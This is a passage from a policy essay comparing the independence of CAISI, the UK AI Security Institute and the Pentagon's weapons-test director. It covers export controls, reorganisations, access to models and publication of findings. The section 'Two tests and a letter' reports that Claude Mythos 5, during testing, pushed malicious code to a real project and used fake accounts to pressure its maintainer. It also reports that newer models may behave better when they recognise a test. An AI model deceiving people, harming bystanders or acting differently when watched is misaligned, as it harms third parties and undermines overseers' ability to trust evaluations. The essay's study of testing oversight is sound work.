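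The White House may have taken its technical advice from the NSA instead. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that it asked the agency to check Amazon's findings and acted after the NSA concluded that users could strip away the safeguards. eWeek is a trade publication retelling the story, so its account calls for some caution. If it is correct, the administration consulted a military buyer about a model even though the department issuing the order had its own testing centre. The NSA's conclusion would also have settled little, since Anthropic had said at the launch that no model could resist every jailbreak. The important question was how much harm this jailbreak allowed, and CAISI's tests might have helped to answer it.

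The order required no test. The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has mostly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and never before on this scale. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

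After the models were taken offline, Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after this change and found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that good, the case for the withdrawal looks weak. But the public has only Anthropic's word for CAISI's finding, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month.

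On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited group of trusted users return to Mythos 5. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. At the time, the Pentagon was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

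A White House official told Axios that the quarrel with the Pentagon was "completely unrelated" to the June order. Just Security noted speculation that the two were connected, and suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat it had in mind.

### From the Commerce Department towards the White House

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee CAISI and also serve as its acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November.

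By then, other parts of the government were taking on work that might have gone to CAISI. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* mentions that the White House left CAISI off its list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo, some officials thought the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

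On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump promised that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

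Clayton is an awkward choice if testers are to be kept separate from buyers. He coordinates federal AI policy, but he is also a senior figure among the buyers. The agencies he oversees are under orders to adopt frontier models "without delay", and his office helped commission the MYSTIC DEPOT evaluation software. His role does not put him in charge of CAISI's tests, and the next reported plan for the centre placed its officials under other people.

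That plan became public on 12 October, when the news site The Information reported that the administration would move three senior CAISI officials, whom it did not name, to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

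A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established the force and would ensure American leadership.

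These accounts are all anonymous, but they come from a serving White House official, a senior Commerce official and two people who have left the government, and they agree on the general direction, so some version of the move has probably taken place. Officially, CAISI remains part of NIST and still does ordinary work there. In December NIST listed a request for comments, open until February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

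### Political pressure or a better hearing

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise the centre's decisions and lead officials to alter or mute its findings to benefit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The events of June give the hopeful reading some support. CAISI's testers were in the right department and had apparently examined the right model, but the decision came out of telephone calls between cabinet members, White House staff and company executives. A tester who works close to Cairncross has a better chance of joining those discussions. The NSA's director must also consult Cairncross and Kratsios before labelling a model, so CAISI's officials might be able to contribute to those decisions too.

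New funding would help show which reading is correct, but none had arrived by November. The Associated Press reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund to the same $10 million appropriation. The larger figure is a fair estimate of what the centre can spend this year, but the appropriation is a better guide to what it can rely on. Transformer also reports that the centre has less than a third as many staff as the UK institute. They still include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

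The critics have the better evidence so far. The White House would now receive the findings first-hand, and it has reportedly already removed a director over his former employer and halted the centre's public reports. An informal reporting line is also worse than a formal one, because if a White House aide asks for a softer conclusion in a meeting, Raman may never know, even though he would answer to Congress for the result. Moving three senior people out of such a small centre could also give them influence but weaken the testing they are supposed to represent.

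### The six questions

| Question | Answer for CAISI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Formally the Commerce Department. The White House reportedly forced out Burns. No law protects the post, and the NIST director fills it on an acting basis. |
| Who controls money and staff? | Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and NIST houses the centre. The White House reportedly planned to take over three of its senior officials. |
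| Who receives the findings? | The Commerce Department, and developers and TRAINS agencies to the extent that the agreements provide. Staff now reportedly answer to a White House office as well. |
| What access is guaranteed? | None. Five developers provide models under voluntary agreements. |
| Who decides on publication? | The administration, which halted public assessments in June. |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic. The commerce secretary can restrict a model through export controls, with or without a test by CAISI. |

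### Which failures came from the military

No report accuses a defence or intelligence agency of altering a CAISI finding, so placing the centre in a civilian department seems to have protected its findings. The military's influence appeared elsewhere, most clearly in late June, when the Pentagon and the NSA reportedly held a veto over the return of a model that other agencies had cleared. Even if the buyer cannot give the tester orders, it can still overrule the tester's advice at the next stage.

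The Burns affair also has an indirect military origin. Anthropic became unwelcome in Washington largely because it had refused the Pentagon's terms. If the White House removed Burns for having worked there, the civilian testing centre lost its director because of the Pentagon's dispute with a supplier, without the Pentagon having to intervene. Keeping the centre in a separate department doesn't prevent this, because the president has authority over both departments.

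Most of the other failures had nothing to do with the military. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees the centre, signed an order, and the government never published the reasons for it. The White House stopped the reports and drew the centre's staff towards itself. Congress gave the centre a small budget and passed no statute for it. Companies could decide how much to show the centre.

The choice of department did make some difference. Axios credits Lutnick and Bessent with helping to calm the dispute, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions within eighteen days, while the Pentagon was still fighting in the autumn to keep its own designation of Anthropic.

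Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. One reason was that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department would give the centre access to national laboratories and supercomputers, but it also has orders to apply AI to national security. The Defense Department would offer military expertise, but the centre would then be part of a department that buys the AI models it tests, and the White House would remain as powerful as before.

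## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, has several times CAISI's budget and still publishes findings, although no statute protects it either. It belongs to a civilian department and works with the defence and intelligence agencies without reporting to them. Its main difficulties in 2026 came from outside the British military. American developers held back some of their new models, and a reorganisation put the institute in the same department as the government's drive to adopt AI.

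### A new name and a narrower remit

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* describes a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The old name suggested a wider focus. The government had taken AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

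Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would no longer work on bias and free speech. The institute remained interested in models that cause harm without a malicious user. Kyle told Parliament in a letter that risks might come "from the models themselves".

A government tester could embarrass the government by studying bias and privacy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) includes among its examples of harm the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and facial recognition in public places without consent. Public authorities are the likely users in both cases. The committee doesn't blame the institute for this, and a small body has to choose its subjects. But a tester that mainly studies what criminals and hostile states might do with AI will seldom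 have to criticise its own government's systems.

### A unit without a statute

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move in a single sentence that also transferred AI strategy and public sector AI adoption. Ministers could move the institute this easily because no Act of Parliament sets out its duties or its place in government.

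An earlier plan would have changed that. Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* then cited media reports that DSIT was drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

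The government's enthusiasm seems to have faded by July 2025. When asked in Parliament about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025, *AI Security Institute*) answered for DSIT that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In 2026 ministers became more open to legislation. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

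The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

Two press comparisons with CAISI imply that the institute has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. ABC News puts the budget at about eight times CAISI's appropriation, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the larger total that Transformer counts for CAISI. Narayan said in his October speech that the institute has over a hundred technical experts. A staff of that size can do much of the institute's testing, so the institute has less need to borrow people from the agencies that buy AI.

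### Help from the security agencies

The institute still needs the intelligence agencies' knowledge. Transformer names the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend their networks, as one of the institute's partners. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency and its closest equivalent to the NSA. The institute's main adviser on hacking therefore belongs to an agency that also has reason to use hacking tools.

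A second partner is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took this partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It also warned that such models introduce security weaknesses of their own. The announcement also supports a milder reading, because a body that tests whether a model can help make chemical weapons has good reason to consult a defence laboratory.

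The government has described these partnerships only in broad terms, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many staff are on loan, which tests the partners run together, whose secure facilities they use, or whether the Ministry of Defence may use the results when it buys models. The last question matters most for independence, and the answer is equally unclear for the American TRAINS taskforce.

The institute's closest personal link to a buyer was through its interim director. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ took the post in September 2025, and the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* identifies him as Adam Beaumont. He presumably brought contacts and an understanding of classified work that few outside candidates could match. An interim head who hopes to return to his old agency might also hesitate to annoy it, but there is no evidence that Beaumont did. By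 September 2026 the institute had another director, Henry de Zoete.

Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the US testing body, CAISI, because he had worked for a developer, whereas Britain chose a director who had worked for an intelligence agency. Either background could bias a tester, but in either case the director could stay out of decisions involving the former employer.

### Access that others can withdraw

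The institute sees unreleased models by agreement with their developers. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, even though developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Access then improved. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested over thirty models by April 2026.

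In September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that the company declined to submit the model. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in Parliament. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Burnham agreeing that AI posed risks to national security and adding that it could also help keep people safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra.

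Later that month the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). For Anthropic this was the second refusal within a month, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access after all (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

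The outcome was good for the institute, but it depended on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco. If the American review is the one led by the NSA, an intelligence agency that uses the models would see them while a civilian tester waited. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose wording covered British government testers, had already shown how exposed the institute is to such decisions.

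When the institute does get access, its work is more visible than CAISI's. Developers publish system cards with their models, describing the tests and the weaknesses found. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. However, Anthropic has said that CAISI tested Fable's safeguards. The cards are an incomplete record of both bodies' work, because developers decide what to include and may leave out anything that came from classified tests.

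### Two tests and a letter

One of the institute's tests measures whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete every step, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. The test is more informative than a set of separate puzzles because an attacker who cannot get past one step may fail entirely. Success in the simulation does not establish how well the model would do against a real company whose staff were watching for intruders.

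Ministers warned businesses about the danger. Narayan said British businesses "should be worried" about the model's ability to find flaws in computer systems. On 15 April 2026 two ministers wrote to business leaders that new models could do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). This response was sensible, but it was aimed at the possible victims, and the government had no power to require anything of the developer.

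The second case occurred in July 2026, when the institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario in several versions. In some, the testers told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

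Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may behave better when they recognise a test, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. In its own assessment, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

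The institute's report revealed that one of its own tests had reached an outsider, and the institute publicly disagreed with a company that had withheld a model from it only weeks before. This is the best evidence that the institute can publish unwelcome findings, because a tester anxious to please would have had reason to keep quiet on both points.

Several parties could nevertheless have stopped the report. The institute is part of a government department, so the responsible minister could have forbidden publication without any legal duty to give a reason. GCHQ could have objected if the report drew on its secrets. Anthropic had no power to censor the institute, but it could have made clear that the institute might lose future access. None of them appears to have blocked the report, which is to the credit of those in office, but their successors could act differently.

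In November the institute's two directors warned the prime minister about the limits of AI safety methods. They wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current methods have "significant limitations". They had no reliable proof that the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the letter on the government's website a day after its date (AI Security Institute, 2026). But publication suited Burnham, who wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so a finding that threatened one of his own projects would be a better test of the institute's independence.

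### Promoting AI and testing it

The Ministry of Defence and the institute answer to different ministers, so a defence official who wants to buy a model quickly cannot order the institute to rush or soften a test. But both of the institute's departments have had their own reasons to want AI to succeed.

The institute was part of DSIT, which also housed the government's plan for exploiting AI. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 lists the institute alongside the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the first AI Growth Zones and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, several times the institute's annual funding.

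The government also made an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* cites this memorandum of understanding on "AI opportunities". When DSIT announced the institute's new name in February 2025, its press release included a statement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He hoped to explore how Claude could improve public services and promised to keep working with the institute on testing. Anthropic was thus offering Claude to the government while also submitting it to the institute for testing.

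For a time, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she gave up these full-time posts in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, which is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. Her earlier double role probably gave the institute more influence than CAISI has ever had. It also meant that a senior tester was helping to shape policies that a bad test result could upset.

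The move to the Cabinet Office added another competing interest. The department now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it both promotes the technology and is responsible for getting officials to use it. Under the nuclear convention's standard, either role would be a reason to keep the tester elsewhere.

Placing the institute in a civilian department has replaced one conflict of interest with another, probably milder one. The Cabinet Office does not need a model for secret operations and has no obvious reason to want a dangerous capability for itself. Its bias is also easier to predict than a defence ministry's, because a department that promotes AI will usually prefer reassuring findings, and readers can allow for that. But its interest extends to the whole industry, while a defence ministry cares mainly about the models it wants to use.

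The government responds that safety and growth support each other. When the institute published a report on AI trends in December 2025, Computer Weekly quoted Narayan as saying that its evidence would help to "unlock" AI's benefits for growth while keeping safety "front and centre". In October 2026 he called public safety his "non-negotiable priority". The Commons committee partly agrees. It argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and it sees testing as a future export business.

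Over many years this is probably right. It is less convincing when a specific result would delay an investment, because the cost is immediate and the gain in trust is hard to see. The government has not explained who would settle such a dispute. However, none of the published findings looks softened to help the industry, and those on Mythos 5 are very unflattering to its developer.

The jobs officials take after leaving government raise a related worry. Sunak, whose government created the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on his appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. In a September 2026 letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote that she was concerned about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role. Moving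 the institute to another department would not address this worry, but requiring departing officials to wait before taking such jobs might.

### The six questions

| Question | Answer for the UK institute in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The government. No statute gives the directors a fixed term or protects them from removal. |
| Who controls money and staff? | The Cabinet Office, since July 2026. The budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. |
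| Who receives the findings? | Ministers, developers and partner agencies. The public sees what the institute publishes. |
| What access is guaranteed? | None. Developers lend models voluntarily, and the White House has asked them to wait. |
| Who decides on publication? | The institute publishes regularly, but ministers could stop it. |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic. The developer may fix the problem, and ministers may warn the public. |

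Parliament is missing from the third row because it has no assured place there. Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses informed. But on 7 September Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away. The institute did appear before the committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

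### What an arm's-length body would change

Reviving the abandoned plan for an arm's-length body would improve several of these answers. A law could give the director a fixed term, require regular reports to Parliament, make it harder for ministers to hold back a finding and keep the institute out of the next reorganisation. But the institute might lose some influence, since its staff would no longer be close colleagues of the people who advise the prime minister.

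Making the institute independent of ministers would not give it access to models. The committee points out that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first, and the White House could still object to the company giving it to the institute.

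The committee wants the government, not the institute, to decide which risks are acceptable, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. This would separate the measurement of risk from the political judgement about it, as Chauncey Starr recommended for nuclear power. But Parliament would need to know a test's result to hold ministers to account for ignoring it.

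## The Pentagon's operational test director: what the law provides and what it achieved

American law guarantees Congress access to test results for major weapons, a guarantee Parliament lacks for AI models. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office) oversees operational tests, in which typical soldiers, sailors or pilots use a weapon under conditions close to combat. Before the Department of Defense can order a major weapon in quantity, the director must give the defense secretary and Congress identical reports on whether it works.

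### Why Congress created the office

The armed services used to judge their own weapons with little outside supervision. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the services set up test commands separate from the weapons' developers, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But these commands answered to the service chiefs, who had a stake in getting the weapons. Joint tests, which several services ran together, came under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 1983 that unrealistic conditions and weak analysis cast serious doubt on the joint tests, and that their place in the Pentagon's organisation may have been part of the cause.

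By 1982 newspapers were regularly reporting failed weapons tests, with help from Pentagon insiders. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, a defence of the test director's office from the Stimson Center think tank, says these reports convinced members of both parties that the services were hiding bad results. Senator David Pryor proposed an amendment to create a testing office outside the purchasing bureaucracy. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry objected strongly. Pryor replied that the services were like students who set, supervised and marked their own exam. President Reagan signed the amendment into law in September 1983.

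The best-known such exam is the testing of the Bradley fighting vehicle, which carries infantry into battle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who supervised tests for the Pentagon, doubted that its aluminium armour would stop Soviet munitions. He feared a hit would set fire to the fuel and then explode the ammunition stored beside the crew. The Army's early tests left the fuel and ammunition out of the vehicle. Burton ordered a live-fire test, in which testers shoot real weapons at a fully loaded vehicle, but soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water the night before. In other tests, officials chose weaker enemy weapons or had testers aim away from anything that could burn.

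Some of the resistance to live-fire testing was in good faith. GAO later told Congress that suitable targets had been scarce, that the techniques for shooting at fully loaded vehicles were immature, and that some experts preferred computer models. But testing a vehicle without its ammunition can't show what happens when that ammunition explodes, however accurate the measurements are.

The Bradley dispute explains the reformers' distrust, but probably not why Congress passed the law when it did. The Stimson Center gives more weight to the press stories about many different weapons, and Congress did not make the director responsible for live-fire testing until 1994.

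The new office soon had a success with the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) recounts that in one test the gun mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft and fired at them. The director reported that the gun was not operationally effective, and the defense secretary cancelled it.

### The director's position in law

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, establishes the post of operational test director. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reprints the text in force in 2026.

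**Appointment and removal.** The president appoints a civilian as director, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The president can also dismiss the director, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The law sets no term of office, does not restrict the reasons for dismissal, and lets the president explain afterwards. The choice of director therefore matters a great deal. The Stimson Center complains that some past directors authorised compromised tests and inaccurate reports.

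**Separation from the purchasers.** The director and staff are independent of the two under secretaries who oversee the development and purchase of weapons, and of everyone else in the department responsible for acquisition. The director may only advise on developmental tests, which engineers use to check whether a design meets its technical specifications. A larger role could leave the director judging a weapon that the office had helped to shape. An amendment of December 2025 works against this separation by requiring the director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system.

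**Access to the secretary.** The director may give views to the defense secretary and the deputy secretary without anyone's approval. Congress added this provision in 1994, a year after deleting a stronger one that said the director reported to the secretary "personally", without intervening review. The law therefore no longer guarantees that the secretary will be the director's immediate superior.

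**Access to information.** The director may see all department records and data that "the Director considers necessary". The services must promptly hand over their operational test results, and the director can send observers to the tests and the preparations for them. Since 2018, the right of access has explicitly covered the data behind computer models that the services propose to use.

**Money and staff.** The president's budget must show the office's funds separately. The law requires the office to have enough staff for the director's duties and, since December 2025, has required the secretary to request enough money. The director may also hire help from federally funded research centers, the kind of body that Mingyan Liu wants to use for AI.

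### The condition for full-rate production

The Pentagon normally buys a new weapon in small batches, called low-rate initial production, before deciding whether to move to full-rate production. For major weapons, Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code places the director's work between these two stages.

Operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the department will buy for the tests, and the weapon's own budget pays for the testing. A service's test agency carries out the plan. Computer modelling, simulation and studies of design documents can supplement the field test but cannot replace it.

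The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would do when the weapon is deployed, such as maintaining it. Contractors that helped develop or produce the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The director may not hire them as advisers on the weapon's testing without a written waiver, which the department's inspector general must review.

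When testing ends, the director gives an opinion on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if typical users can accomplish its mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and maintainable enough for use in the field. The report goes to the secretary, the two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The committees must receive it "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary did. The secretary may attach comments but cannot soften the report's wording, as an official might have done with the report on Larch.

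The department may not make its final decision on full-rate production until the committees have the report. It may put the weapon into use sooner, but the report must then follow as soon as practicable.

### What happens after a bad report

A bad report does not stop a purchase, because section 4171 requires the department to complete the tests and deliver the report, but not to get a favourable result. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) names three systems that the Pentagon approved for full-rate production although the director had reported that they had not proved both effective and suitable. They were the M1A2 tank, the C-17 transport aircraft and Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks targets on the ground. Joint STARS had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing.

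The director also cannot prevent low-rate production, which may continue for years. In March 2014 the Marine Corps received permission to begin producing a new radar at a low rate, although the director had refused to approve the overall test plan because of doubts about the radar's reliability. GAO found in 1997 that the services disputed whether the director could demand or approve follow-on tests of their repairs after full-rate production began, and that Congress had no right to a detailed report on those tests.

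The director's strongest power is to refuse to approve a plan for operational testing before the test begins. Without that approval the test cannot start, and without the test the weapon cannot reach full-rate production. Directors seldom refuse. Between 2010 and 2014 they approved 620 test documents and rejected 14, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). Some of the rejected plans were later approved with changes. The services know they need the director's approval, so most of the bargaining happens before the director has to refuse a plan.

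| Question | Answer for DOT&E under the law in force in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president, with the Senate's consent to the appointment. The president must give Congress the reasons for a removal. |
| Who controls money and staff? | The Department of Defense, within a separately stated budget that Congress approves. |
| Who receives the findings? | The defense secretary, the under secretaries and the congressional defence committees, in identical form. |
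| What access is guaranteed? | All records and data in the department that the director considers necessary, and a place for observers at tests. |
| Who decides on publication? | The director must give Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version. Section 4171 does not require publication of the reports on individual weapons. |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic. The department may buy the weapon once Congress has the report. |

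### How well it worked

The office began badly, and a good statute was not enough to produce good tests within five years. GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) found that the office had observed only a few operational tests and did not always know what had influenced the results. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapons and concluded that the office had affected some tests but had "minimal impact on major production decisions". In the same review, GAO wrote that test findings still tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat.

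GAO's 1997 review was more favourable. It covered 13 major Army, Navy and Air Force weapons, at stages from early assessment to full production. GAO staff interviewed 12 of the director's officers and 27 from the services' test agencies, and checked their accounts against documents where they could. The director had obtained more testing for eight of the weapons and more realistic testing for nine. For five, the director's conclusions differed from the service's and were often less favourable to the weapon.

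The director made testing of the Javelin anti-tank missile more realistic simply by requiring soldiers to carry it a representative distance before firing. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. The director also insisted on testing a mass drop of paratroopers and equipment from the C-17 before the production decision, although the Air Force wanted to wait until afterward. The tests confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft flying close together could make parachutes collapse. The aircraft therefore had to fly so far apart that a drop the Army hoped to complete in about thirty minutes took two and a half hours.

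Other disputes were about wording. When hills blocked Joint STARS's view of the ground, the Air Force wanted to write that there was "nothing significant to report". The director objected because the crew could not see anything.

The M1A2 tank shows that a critical report can lead to safety fixes even when it doesn't stop production. Army testers had found the tank suitable, but the director called it unsafe because the turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned people and a machine gun fired by accident. The Pentagon approved full-rate production anyway, but the defense secretary required more tests, which the Army considered unnecessary. In 1995 the turret still moved by itself, and the testers had to suspend the trial. After further design changes, testing resumed in July 1996 and found that the safety problems had been solved.

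GAO concluded that the office's effectiveness rested on its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. The commanders of all three service test agencies supported an independent office, although the Air Force's commander criticised some of its work. The office's independence also appears to have helped testers within those agencies, whose officers said they found it easier to express unpopular views when the director backed them.

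However, GAO included only weapons that both the director's office and the service's lead test agency said the director had influenced. The thirteen cases therefore show that the office could improve a test, but not how often it did. GAO also said its method couldn't show whether the extra tests were necessary or worth their cost, or whether services planned better tests because they expected the director's scrutiny.

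GAO also found that the office's authorised staff for operational testing fell from 48 to 41 between 1990 and 1997, while the number of programmes it oversaw rose from 186 to 219. The Pentagon had begun to put the director's officers on joint teams with programme managers to settle disagreements early. One officer described being the only dissenter in a meeting of thirty people.

GAO followed a later case, the P-8A Poseidon, from the test to the purchase. The P-8A is a Navy patrol aircraft, and hunting submarines is one of its main jobs. The director advised the Navy to consider delaying the operational test because of known defects, but the Navy went ahead and completed it in 2013. About a month before the test, the Navy dropped the part on searching wide areas for submarines because it wanted to wait for better equipment. The director reported that the aircraft could not do the full range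 of anti-submarine tasks. He said it would search effectively only if someone first told the crew fairly precisely where to look, or if the Navy added a wide-area search capability.

The Navy thought it unfair to mark the aircraft down for a capability it had postponed. The director thought the Navy's plans for testing the next version were inadequate, and said he would not submit his report on the first version until he and the Navy agreed on a better plan. Full-rate production could not begin without the report, so the Navy had good reason to settle. It accepted a plan with enough variety in its flights and a complete test of submarine hunting, which required more money, and then began full-rate production on schedule.

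The result was a compromise. The Navy bought an aircraft that could not yet do all of its job, and the director got a serious test of the missing capability by withholding the report, which also delayed the information that the law was meant to give Congress.

### The complaint about cost and delay

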